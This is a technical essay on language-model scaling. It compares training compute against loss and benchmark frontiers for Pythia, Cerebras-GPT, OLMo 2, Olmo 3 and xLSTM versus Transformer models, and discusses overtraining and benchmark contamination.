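The research group EleutherAI wanted to study how models change with size and over the course of training, which is easier if every model reads the same text in the same order. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues describe eight sizes, each trained on 299.9 billion tokens. The smallest, with 70 million parameters, therefore had about 4,300 tokens per parameter, and the largest, with 12 billion, had 25. (Without its vocabulary tables the smallest has only 18.9 million parameters, which would make the ratio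 almost 15,900.)

Training the smallest Pythia model took 1.6×10²⁰ FLOPs, about 60 times as many as the smallest Cerebras-GPT model. The largest model in each family took nearly the same amount, 2.4×10²² for Pythia and 2.3×10²² for Cerebras-GPT.

### The frontier and the distance from it

Dey and colleagues fitted this frontier to the Cerebras models' losses on the Pile's test text:

L(C) = 0.5066 + (C / 5.984×10²²)^(−0.0737)

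Increasing compute tenfold reduces the part of the loss above the curve's floor of 0.5066 by about 16 per cent. That floor is only loosely determined, because the lowest loss in the family is 1.572, far above it. The curve predicts well within the range of the models. A similar fit to the models up to 6.7 billion parameters predicted the 13-billion-parameter model's loss to within 0.5 per cent. Pythia uses a different tokenizer, so Dey and colleagues converted its losses to the Cerebras tokenizer's units before comparing them.

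They also give a formula for how far a model falls behind the frontier when its tokens per parameter, τ, differ from 20:

relative increase in loss = 0.023 × (ln √(20/τ))²

They fitted this to points read off a chart in DeepMind's paper, so the Pythia results are an independent test of it. All the measured gaps below except the last come from putting the published losses and rounded compute figures into the frontier formula. Dey and colleagues report the last one. The final column is the compute each model used divided by the compute needed on the frontier for the same loss.

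| Pythia model | Tokens per parameter | Measured gap in loss | Gap from the formula | Compute used, relative to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4,300 | 22% | 17% | 32 times |
| 410 million | 730 | 6.6% | 7.4% | 3.3 times |
| 1 billion | 300 | 3.5% | 4.2% | 1.9 times |
| 1.4 billion | 214 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 1.6 times |
| 2.8 billion | 107 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.4 times |
| 6.9 billion | 43 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.1 times |
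| 12 billion | 25 | 0.3% | under 0.1% | 1.1 times |

These losses vary by about 0.35% across random seeds, so the two largest Pythia models are indistinguishable from models on the frontier.

A model can therefore sit well behind the frontier even if its data and architecture are sound. All the Pythia models share the same text, tokenizer and basic architecture, so a flaw in any of these should have put the 12-billion-parameter model behind too. The models in the table differ mainly in how their compute was split between parameters and training tokens.

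Batch size may also explain part of the 70-million-parameter model's extra gap. Every Pythia model processed about 2.1 million tokens per update, while the smallest Cerebras model processed 246,000. Biderman and colleagues saw no convergence problems with such large batches, but a run can converge and still use its tokens inefficiently. The formula is also least reliable for this model, because few of DeepMind's runs went past 100 tokens per parameter.

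The distances in the table are measured from a fitted curve. No Cerebras model strictly dominates the Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, because Cerebras trained no models at those compute budgets. The overtrained models compare slightly better on benchmarks than on loss. Pythia 2.8B averaged 51.3 per cent on seven common-sense and language tasks, essentially tying with the 6.7-billion-parameter Cerebras model, which averaged 51.2 per cent but used 3 per cent more compute and had a lower loss.

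Pythia looks much better than Cerebras-GPT at similar model sizes. Pythia 2.8B beats the 2.7-billion-parameter Cerebras-GPT model by five points on the same tasks, but training it took five and a half times the compute.

### Correcting for the split

To compare two recipes rather than two training lengths, we have to remove this effect. The cleanest way is to train both at the same number of tokens per parameter. Cerebras did this within its later Celerity family, which Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling with Collapse*. The family has five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, in separate series at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. *InfoLaw* (2026) instead keeps tokens per parameter at a fixed multiple of the compute-optimal ratio, which matters if that ratio changes with compute.

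For models that already exist, the correction needs a fitted surface. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, start from the Chinchilla formula, assume that its exponents α and β are equal, and replace N and D with compute C and tokens per parameter M:

L(C, M) = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η), where η = α/2

The exponent on C does not depend on M. On logarithmic axes, the loss above E therefore falls along parallel straight lines, one for each ratio, and overtraining moves a model to a higher line without changing its slope. If M* is the best ratio, training at M multiplies the loss above E by

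P = ½ × [(M/M*)^η + (M/M*)^(−η)]

and the model uses P^(1/η) times the compute that the best split would need for the same loss. With α = 0.35, close to the corrected Chinchilla fit, and M* = 20, that is 1.25 times the compute at 100 tokens per parameter, 1.6 times at 200 and 5.4 times at 2,000.

Gadre and colleagues tested whether such a surface predicts the loss of overtrained models much larger than those it was fitted to. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three web-based datasets, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted the surface to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. It predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter, to within 0.7 per cent. Training that model took 300 times the compute of the five runs combined. On the Cerebras frontier near that compute budget,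 a 0.7 per cent difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 15 per cent in compute.

Their predictions for benchmarks were less consistent. They converted loss to error rate with a second fitted curve, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the RedPajama dataset, the predicted average error rate over 17 tasks was within 0.05 per cent of the true figure. Predictions for single tasks were often poor, and the worst one they list was off by 82 per cent. When they left a 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit, the predicted average was off by 10.6 per cent.

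Applied to three of the invented models from the opening section, the correction changes the ranking:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Compute used (FLOPs) | Compute needed at 20 tokens per parameter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (7 billion) | 286 | 8.4×10²² | 4.6×10²² | 58 |
| C (7 billion) | 2,143 | 6.3×10²³ | 1.1×10²³ | 64 |
| D (13 billion) | 385 | 3.9×10²³ | 1.9×10²³ | 65 |

D dominated C on the original chart. On the corrected compute scale, a line from B to D gives a score of about 62.4 at C's compute, below C's actual score of 64. C's developer seems to have had better data or a better design and used that advantage to make the model small.

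The correction is least reliable for models trained furthest past the compute-optimal point. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Loss kept falling even at 10,000 tokens per parameter, though they trained only the smallest size at that ratio. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula only to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much further training would reduce loss. None of their fits described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

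A surface that overestimates the benefit of extra tokens underestimates how far an overtrained model has fallen behind. The figures for Pythia 70M also suggest this, with 17 per cent predicted and 22 per cent measured. C's corrected compute is therefore probably still too high, and the true figure would put its recipe further ahead.

### Why developers overtrain

Since a smaller model is cheaper to run, Sardana and colleagues add the compute for training and for use together:

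lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

T is the total number of input and output tokens the model processes during inference. The factor is 2 because inference needs only the forward pass.

Model C took 2.4×10²³ more FLOPs to train than model D, but it uses 1.4×10¹⁰ FLOPs per token at inference, compared with 2.6×10¹⁰ for D. This saving of 1.2×10¹⁰ FLOPs per token offsets C's extra training compute after 20 trillion inference tokens. D also scores one point higher. If D's developer stopped training at about 4 trillion tokens to match C's score, C would need about 26 trillion inference tokens to offset its extra training compute.

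How much overtraining is worthwhile depends on how much the model will be used and the quality the developer wants. Sardana and colleagues calculate that a developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 30-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens in use, would save 28 per cent of the total compute for training and use by training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much text. If expected use is much smaller than the training set, the compute-optimal split is close to the best choice. Dey and colleagues also counted both training and use when they compared Cerebras-GPT with Pythia, and found that most Cerebras-GPT models had lower loss for their total compute until use reached roughly 200 billion tokens.

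Counting FLOPs understates the case for small models. Chips typically achieve 40 to 60 per cent of their peak speed during training, but this can fall to about 1 per cent when a model writes text, because it produces one token at a time. If C and D ran at 50 per cent in training and 1 per cent in use, C would make up for its extra chip time after 0.4 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion. Real break-even points vary widely, because models read text at close to training speed and developers often store the finished model's parameters at lower precision to make it cheaper to run.

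Shrinking a model further without raising its loss takes increasing amounts of extra training compute. Bergsma and colleagues estimate that a model trained at 234 tokens per parameter can match the loss of a compute-optimal model while being 62 per cent smaller, but needs 67 per cent more training compute. Doubling that compute would shrink the model only from 38 to about 27 per cent of the compute-optimal size. They therefore chose 234 as the highest ratio for Celerity. They also cite growing evidence that heavily overtrained models are harder to fine-tune and lose more quality at lower precision. Many developers still use much higher ratios. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

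### When a model gets many attempts

These calculations assume that a user takes a model's first answer. A system can also generate many answers and keep one that passes a check, such as a program that passes its tests. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A small model is weaker on each attempt but can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked how this changes the best split of training compute between parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*. They fixed a training budget of 6ND and a separate inference budget of 2Nk, where k is the number of attempts, so a model with half the parameters gets twice as many attempts.

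They used 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, at 12 training budgets from 1.25×10¹⁶ to 2.56×10¹⁹ FLOPs. Of these, 85 came from the study by Porian and colleagues that explained the disagreement between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws. They trained the other 21 with the same settings but more tokens per parameter.

One of their two methods adds a term for the number of attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

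L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

Here L is the average of −ln(pass@k) over the questions. Since k equals the budget for use divided by 2N, a larger model has fewer attempts and a larger last term. Repeating the calculus of the previous section gives this condition for the best split:

α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β + γ·G/k^γ

Without the last term this is the Chinchilla condition. With it, the left side has to be larger, so the best N is smaller.

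The other method models accuracy directly. It lets the success probability vary from question to question, because putting the average probability into the pass@k formula would overestimate pass@k. Under both methods, the best choice is a much smaller model trained for much longer, and modelling accuracy directly leads to even more overtraining.

Roberts and colleagues checked the forecasts by comparing the best of the 21 new models with the best conventionally trained one on eight tasks. All had a training budget of 2.56×10¹⁹ FLOPs and a budget for use of 2×10⁹, enough for one pass through a 1-billion-parameter model. These are four of the tasks, with ratios calculated from 6ND:

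| Task | Overtrained model (tokens per parameter) | Success | Conventional model (tokens per parameter) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37 million (3,100) | 49.9% | 455 million (21) | 27.3% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million (600) | 14.6% | 901 million (5) | 5.8% |
| Spatial reasoning | 37 million (3,100) | 6.0% | 901 million (5) | 1.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 149 million (190) | 0.14% | 611 million (11) | 0.07% |

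The overtrained model won on all eight tasks, and on six of them it had 37 million parameters. On LAMBADA, it was one-twelfth the size of the conventional model and was trained on about 150 times as many tokens per parameter. It had 27 attempts per question, compared with 2.2 for the larger model. If all the questions were equally hard, the small model would need a success rate of 2.5 per cent per attempt to reach its score, and the large model would need 13.5 per cent to reach its own.

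LAMBADA is the fairest of these comparisons. On five of the eight tasks, the conventional model was trained on only about 5 tokens per parameter. Gadre and colleagues found that models trained at this ratio deviate from the usual trend, so some of the advantage on those tasks may come from a weak baseline.

The advantage remained after fine-tuning on the three tasks that had training data, though the recommended amount of overtraining fell somewhat. After one form of fine-tuning, an 84-million-parameter model scored 66.8 per cent on SciQ, a set of science questions, while a 347-million-parameter model scored 57.6 per cent.

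It is uncertain how well this result applies to large models. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 390,000 times their largest training budget, and fits to the 85 conventional models already overestimated the performance of the new overtrained ones. They also calculated success rates from the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, without generating answers. Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, so the result applies where answers are easy to check. The budget does not include this checking, which increases with the number of attempts and is therefore greatest for the smallest models.

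## OLMo 2: finished open models plotted against their training compute

Cerebras and EleutherAI trained on the same text, which made their two model families easy to compare. Most frontier charts instead show finished models from many developers, with different data, designs and training lengths. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) opens with one such chart. The paper describes three open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, and states that the OLMo 2 base models "sit at the Pareto frontier of performance to training compute". The institute released the training data, code and logs, so outsiders can check this claim in unusual detail.

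In April 2024, Interconnects' *The end of the “best open LLM”* had already plotted open models' scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions, against their training compute. The French company Mistral had not published its token counts, so the chart used a rumoured figure of 10 trillion. That gives 7.8×10²³ FLOPs for Mixtral-8x7B. A count of 2 trillion would give 1.6×10²³ and make the model look like an extreme outlier. Walsh and colleagues left Mistral's models off their chart.

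### Rebuilding the chart

The vertical axis is the plain average of ten benchmark scores. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (common sense), and AGIEval (admission exams). In the other four, the model writes its answer: Natural Questions and TriviaQA (facts), DROP (questions about a passage), and GSM8K (school maths problems).

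The horizontal axis is 6ND. These sums reproduce the published figures:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | 6ND (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.3 billion | 4.05 trillion | 1.8×10²³ |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.7 billion | 5.6 trillion | 4.6×10²³ |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32.2 billion | 6.6 trillion | 1.3×10²⁴ |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2×10²³ |

The table of base models wrongly lists Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B at 1.6×10²⁴ FLOPs, the same as the 14B model. A later table lists it at 3.5×10²⁴, which matches 6ND for 18 trillion tokens, the most that Alibaba says it used for any model in the family.

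With that correction, nine of the 18 models with known compute are on the frontier. From least to most compute, they are Amber 7B, DCLM 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Gemma 2 9B, OLMo 2 13B, OLMo 2 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. These include all three OLMo 2 models, as Walsh and colleagues say. With the uncorrected figure, Gemma 3 27B would not be on the frontier.

### Same size or same compute

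The next table groups the main models by size. The last column divides each model's compute by the frontier's compute at the same score, estimated by interpolating linearly between frontier points in log compute.

| Size | Model | Average score | Compute (10²³ FLOPs) | Compute relative to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 billion | Gemma 2 9B | 67.8 | 4.4 | on it |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.4 | 8.2 | 2.0 times |
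| | OLMo 2 7B | 62.9 | 1.8 | on it |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 times |
| | DCLM 7B | 56.9 | 1.0 | on it |
| 12–14 billion | Qwen 2.5 14B | 72.3 | 16 | 1.5 times |
| | OLMo 2 13B | 68.3 | 4.6 | on it |
| | StableLM 2 12B | 62.2 | 2.9 | 1.7 times |
| | Llama 2 13B | 54.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 times |
| 27–32 billion | Qwen 2.5 32B | 74.9 | 35 | on it |
| | Gemma 3 27B | 74.7 | 23 | on it |
| | OLMo 2 32B | 73.3 | 13 | on it |
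| | Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 | 21 | 2.4 times |

Qwen 2.5 14B is off the frontier because OLMo 2 32B scores higher with less training compute, even though Qwen 2.5 14B leads models of its size by four points. Qwen 2.5 7B is also off the frontier, since OLMo 2 13B scores higher with less compute. It beats OLMo 2 7B by 4.5 points, but its training took more than four times the compute. DCLM 7B scores lowest in its size group but is on the frontier because no model trained with less compute comes close to its score.

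Much of this reordering comes from how many tokens per parameter each developer trained on. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on about 1,900 and Qwen 2.5 7B on up to 2,400, while the three OLMo 2 models were trained on between 200 and 560. The previous section's correction to 20 tokens per parameter puts Llama 3.1 8B at 1.4×10²³ FLOPs and OLMo 2 7B at 0.7×10²³, which shrinks the gap between them from fourfold to twofold. It puts Qwen 2.5 14B at 4.1×10²³ and OLMo 2 32B at 8.2×10²³, so OLMo 2 32B would no longer dominate Qwen 2.5 14B.

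The correction is rough at ratios as high as Qwen's and Llama's, but it suggests that OLMo 2's lead over Qwen on this chart comes more from shorter training than from a better recipe. Alibaba chose to use extra training compute on models that take little compute to run.

### How firmly each point holds

Each OLMo 2 model moves the frontier set by the other 15 models. OLMo 2 7B has a compute multiplier of 1.7 over that frontier, OLMo 2 32B has 1.4 and OLMo 2 13B has only 1.1.

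OLMo 2 7B and 32B stay on the frontier whichever single benchmark is left out. The best model trained with less compute than OLMo 2 7B scores six points lower, and the equivalent gap for OLMo 2 32B is five points. OLMo 2 13B's position is less certain, because Gemma 2 9B used slightly less compute and scored only about 0.4 points lower. Random variation in which questions a test includes gives each ten-benchmark average a standard error of about 0.3 points, so this gap could be due to chance. Leaving out any one of Natural Questions, DROP or GSM8K puts Gemma 2 9B ahead and takes OLMo 2 13B off the frontier.

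Mistral Small 24B averages 75.2, about two points higher than OLMo 2 32B, but Mistral has not disclosed how many tokens it used for training. If it used fewer than about 9 trillion, Mistral Small would dominate OLMo 2 32B, scoring higher with less training compute.

Walsh and colleagues consulted six of the ten benchmarks while developing the models and kept the other four (AGIEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA) mostly aside as held-out tests. The averages below use the individual benchmark scores in their table.

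| Model | Compute (10²³ FLOPs) | Six multiple-choice | Six development | Four held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM 7B | 1.0 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 49.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.8 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 70.9 | 71.2 | 62.8 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 4.6 | 68.0 | 72.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.2 | 72.9 | 68.9 | 65.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13 | 74.3 | 77.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 16 | 78.5 | 72.7 | 71.6 |

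On the held-out tests, OLMo 2 7B and 32B stay on the frontier, but Gemma 2 9B dominates OLMo 2 13B. Walsh and colleagues conclude that gains on the development benchmarks "largely translate" to the held-out ones, which is fair for two of the three models. They add that other developers may have tuned their models on the held-out tests, which would put OLMo 2 at a disadvantage. They urge all developers to declare which benchmarks they monitor.

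In the multiple-choice column, OLMo 2 7B beats DCLM 7B by only half a point while using 1.8 times the compute. It scores more than 21 points higher on both DROP and GSM8K, which account for most of its lead on the full average.

### Compute missing from the horizontal axis

A developer can make a model's compute look lower by not counting some of its training, so the OLMo 2 token totals need checking. The institute trained each model in two stages, first on mostly web text and then, in a stage called mid-training, on a smaller, selected mix while the learning rate fell to zero. It repeated mid-training several times from the same starting point, with the data in different orders or amounts, and averaged the parameters of the resulting models.

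The token totals include every mid-training run. OLMo 2 7B had 3.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and three mid-training runs of 50 billion each, for a total of 4.05 trillion. OLMo 2 13B had 5 trillion tokens of pretraining, three mid-training runs of 100 billion each and one of 300 billion, for a total of 5.6 trillion.

The compute totals leave out the experiments done to develop the models. Walsh and colleagues tested several learning rates, apparently on the 7B model, and trained with one alternative for 2 trillion tokens. The runs they list for these tests used about 3.3 trillion tokens in addition to the released model's training. Trials of mid-training data add roughly another trillion, so the experiments together used about as much compute as the finished 7B model. These experiments also guided the two larger models, and other developers leave out their own experiments too. The chart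 therefore shows the compute needed to repeat a known training recipe, which is much less than the compute needed to find one.

The 6ND estimate for Gemma 2 9B leaves out some of the compute used for distillation. Google trained the model to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher model, which also has to process the training text, at 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token. Over Gemma's 8 trillion tokens, a teacher of only 1.3 billion parameters would add 0.2×10²³ FLOPs and bring the total up to OLMo 2 13B's. A teacher of 27 billion would almost double Gemma's compute, to 8.7×10²³. Since the teacher was larger than the 9-billion-parameter student, counting it puts Gemma's total above OLMo 2 13B's, so OLMo 2 13B stays on the frontier.

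OLMo 2's training data also includes text written by other models. For mid-training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote a collection of maths problems into about 6.5 billion tokens of text, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote another 230 million. Generating the Qwen text took about 10²⁰ FLOPs, less than 0.1 per cent of OLMo 2 7B's training compute. Training Qwen 2.5 7B itself took 4.6 times as much compute as training OLMo 2 7B. A developer who can download Qwen for free has no reason to count Qwen's training compute, but it matters more to someone asking how much compute the field needed to produce a model as good as OLMo 2.

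FLOPs also leave out wasted machine time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for the institute's next 32-billion-parameter model. Training on 5.8 trillion tokens at the normal speed of 1,960 tokens per second per chip would take about 820,000 chip-hours. The base model's training stages took about 1.04 million, so roughly a fifth of the time went to crashes, restarts, merging and evaluation.

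### Skills added late in training

Mid-training used between 4 and 11 per cent of each OLMo 2 model's tokens but had a large effect on the scores.

| Model | Average before mid-training | Average after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.0 | 62.9 | 24.1 | 67.5 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 58.9 | 68.3 | 37.3 | 75.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 66.3 | 73.3 | 56.2 | 78.8 |

None of the three models would be on the frontier without this stage. DCLM 7B would dominate the 7B model, StableLM 2 12B would dominate the 13B, and Gemma 2 9B would dominate the 32B. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier checkpoints, because their learning rate had not finished decaying.

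Walsh and colleagues separated the effect of the learning-rate decay from that of the new data mix. They first trained the 7B checkpoint on 50 billion more tokens of its ordinary pretraining mix while lowering the learning rate to zero. Its average on a set of multiple-choice tasks rose from 69.6 to 74.0, but its score on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 28.5 to 27.0. With a mix that included maths sources and better web text, the multiple-choice average was only slightly higher, at 75.7, but the GSM8K score was 52. The decay therefore accounts for most of the multiple-choice gain and none of the maths gain.

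The institute aimed some of the maths data directly at GSM8K. This data included the benchmark's own training questions and 7,924 copies of them with the numbers changed. The rewritten maths problems also imitate GSM8K. The developers used 200 questions from the test set to choose between data mixes, then reported results on the other 1,119. GSM8K is therefore a weak held-out test, but OLMo 2 7B and 32B stay on the held-out frontier when GSM8K is excluded.

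This changes what a frontier measures, though it doesn't break the usual rules. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied the effect in 56 base models with known compute in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the difference between the two groups became small and statistically insignificant.

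The researchers also drew one frontier for the older models and another for all the models together. Fine-tuning shrank the area between the two curves to about a sixth of its original size, so most of the apparent progress in score per FLOP had come from familiarity with the type of question. Memorised test questions probably don't explain the newer models' advantage, because on MMLU it disappeared when the researchers scored each answer separately instead of listing the options A to D.

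However, fine-tuning all models in the same way does not cleanly remove the effect of leaked test questions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can improve or worsen a model's test results depending on how many test questions were in its pretraining data, because the model partly forgets what it had memorised.

The institute applied its instruction-tuning recipe, Tülu 3, to Llama 3.1 8B and later used a slightly modified version on OLMo 2 7B. Before tuning, OLMo led by 11 points on GSM8K and by 1.1 on the ten-benchmark average. Afterwards, the Llama-based model led by 2.5 points on GSM8K and by 4.2 on a different average of ten tests for instruction-tuned models. OLMo 2 7B still used a quarter of Llama's training compute, but the chart of base models understates how good Llama 3.1 8B is as a starting point for an assistant.

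Answer format also affects DROP scores. DROP gives partial credit for words that overlap with the reference answer, so a correct answer in an unexpected form can lose marks. In tests by Ettinger and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B scored 53.7 on the written version and 86.6 on a multiple-choice version, while OLMo 2 32B scored 76.3 and 68.6. The ranking reverses, so Qwen's low DROP score probably reflects how it writes its answers more than how well it reads. DROP is also the only benchmark whose removal would clearly raise Qwen 2.5 14B's average above OLMo 2 32B's.

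### Olmo 3 and six times fewer tokens

The institute released Olmo 3 in late 2025. Ettinger and colleagues say that Olmo 3 Think 32B, the version trained to reason step by step, comes close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and the stages described for the Olmo 3 32B base model add up to 5.8 trillion. Because the two models are nearly the same size, the Olmo model also used about a sixth of the pretraining compute.

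An updated version, Olmo 3.1 Think, leads Qwen 3 32B by 78.1 to 70.9 on AIME 2025, a maths competition, but trails it by 57.5 to 67.3 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These scores reflect reinforcement learning and other post-training, which the token count leaves out. The update alone took another 21 days on 224 chips, or about 11 per cent of the chip-hours that the base model needed. Alibaba did not release a base version of Qwen 3 32B, so outsiders cannot compare the results of pretraining alone. They also cannot tell how well Qwen would have scored if Alibaba had stopped at 6 trillion tokens.

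The base models are easier to compare. Ettinger and colleagues group their benchmarks by skill into maths, code, science questions, other multiple-choice questions and written answers. They keep four more tests held out. Adding compute to their same-size table gives a new frontier:

| Base model | Compute (10²³ FLOPs) | Average of five skill groups | Average of four held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
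| Olmo 3 32B | 11 | 68.3 | 44.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 13 | 62.6 | 35.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 21 | 66.0 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 69.0 | 44.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 35 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Apertus 70B | 63 | 57.3 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 | 69.2 | 45.8 |

Olmo 3 32B dominates OLMo 2 32B, Gemma 2 27B and Apertus 70B on both averages. Its gains over OLMo 2 are mostly in code, where the score rose from 20.5 to 39.7, and maths, where it rose from 53.9 to 61.9. The score on science questions fell slightly, from 75.3 to 74.5. The developers had again added a lot of maths and code data, but all four held-out scores rose too, so the improvement extends beyond the benchmarks they were tracking.

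Qwen 2.5 32B leads Olmo 3 by 2.3 points on the skill groups and by 11 on the held-out tests. Two of the four held-out tests cover code and maths, where Qwen is strong, but its lead on the code and maths skill groups averages only 5.7 points. Olmo 3's developers may have fitted their recipe somewhat to the main benchmarks, or Alibaba may have used the held-out tests when developing Qwen.

Open data also let outsiders look for leaked test questions. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 per cent of its pretraining data for semantic duplicates, which pose the same problem as a test question in different words. Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76 per cent of the problems they checked from the programming contest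 site CodeForces. The filters that developers normally use to remove test questions caught at most 6.5 per cent of these duplicates. They also found exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzle benchmark in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3's Instruct models, an error the institute has since fixed.

To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were rewritten questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Scores on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points. They had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo 3's own data, so the experiment shows how much such duplicates can raise a score but doesn't measure any inflation in Olmo 3's results.

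Olmo 3 32B scored 59.6 on MBPP, one of the seven benchmarks in Olmo 3's code group, compared with 37.1 for OLMo 2. Duplicates could account for part of that rise, but the score also rose from 8.2 to 21.8 on LBPP, a harder set of Python problems that the developers held out. Alibaba, Google and Meta have not released their training data, so outsiders cannot run the same search on the models that share the frontier with Olmo 3.

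## xLSTM against the Transformer: comparing two architectures across a range of compute

The models in the OLMo 2 chart differ in data, architecture and training length, so the chart cannot show which of these put a model on the frontier. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled comparison that changed only the architecture. They trained Transformers and a recurrent architecture called xLSTM on the same data at many sizes, and drew a frontier of loss against compute for each.

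### Attention and recurrence

A Transformer's attention layers compare each token with every earlier token in the context, so the total attention work grows with the square of the text's length. A recurrent network instead updates a fixed-size memory after each token, so its work per token stays the same however long the text is. In the 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, each layer's memory holds about 1 million numbers. A Transformer of the same size stores about 67 million numbers per layer after 8,192 tokens, and twice as many after 16,384.

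Older recurrent networks were slow to train because they had to process tokens one after another. xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM networks of the 1990s, divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens during training and does most of the computation within each chunk in parallel.

### The experiment

Beck and colleagues trained 292 Transformers and 380 xLSTM models, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Training compute ranged from 2.8×10¹⁸ to 8.5×10²² FLOPs, a factor of about 30,000. They trained all the models on DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages, with the same tokenizer. Most runs used a context length of 8,192 tokens.

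One part of the study used a grid of six model sizes and seven token-to-parameter ratios (22, 44, 110, 220, 550, 1,100 and 2,200). Not every combination was trained, and the loss surfaces were fitted to 31 Transformer and 35 xLSTM results from the grid. The other part used isoFLOP profiles at five budgets from 6×10¹⁸ to 6×10²⁰ FLOPs.

The Transformers followed the design of Meta's Llama 2. Both architectures used optimizer settings from an earlier 7-billion-parameter xLSTM, and the researchers tuned the learning rate for selected sizes. The grid includes two learning rates for four of the six xLSTM sizes but only two of the Transformer sizes, so any imbalance in tuning probably favours xLSTM.

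### Counting attention

The rule C ≈ 6ND gives a Transformer and an xLSTM the same compute if they have the same number of parameters and training tokens. It would hide the very difference the study set out to measure, so Beck and colleagues counted the operations in each part of the network. For one token in one layer, the main terms that 6ND leaves out of the forward pass are

attention: 2nd

xLSTM memory: h × [4qv + 64(q + v)]

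Here n is the context length, d is the network's width, h is the number of separate memories in a layer, and q and v are the dimensions of each memory. Only the attention term contains n. Including the backward pass roughly triples both terms.

In the 7-billion-parameter models, each layer does about 400 million operations per token with its stored weights. For sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 67 million, or 17 per cent, while the xLSTM memory adds about 5 million, or 1 per cent.

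The next table uses the detailed count for the smallest and largest models in the grid. Each figure is the Transformer's training compute divided by that of an xLSTM of the same size trained on the same number of tokens.

| Model size | 2,048-token context | 8,192-token context | 16,384-token context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.12 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| 7 billion | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.31 |

The difference is greater for small models because attention takes a larger share of their compute. Comparing small models at a long context length therefore gives the recurrent design an advantage that shrinks as the models grow.

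Context length also changes the best Transformer size for a given compute budget. According to the isoFLOP fits, the best Transformer for 10²⁰ FLOPs has about 810 million parameters at a context length of 2,048 tokens, but only 610 million at 16,384, because attention uses more of the compute. The best xLSTM stays between 1.0 and 1.1 billion parameters.

### The size of the gap

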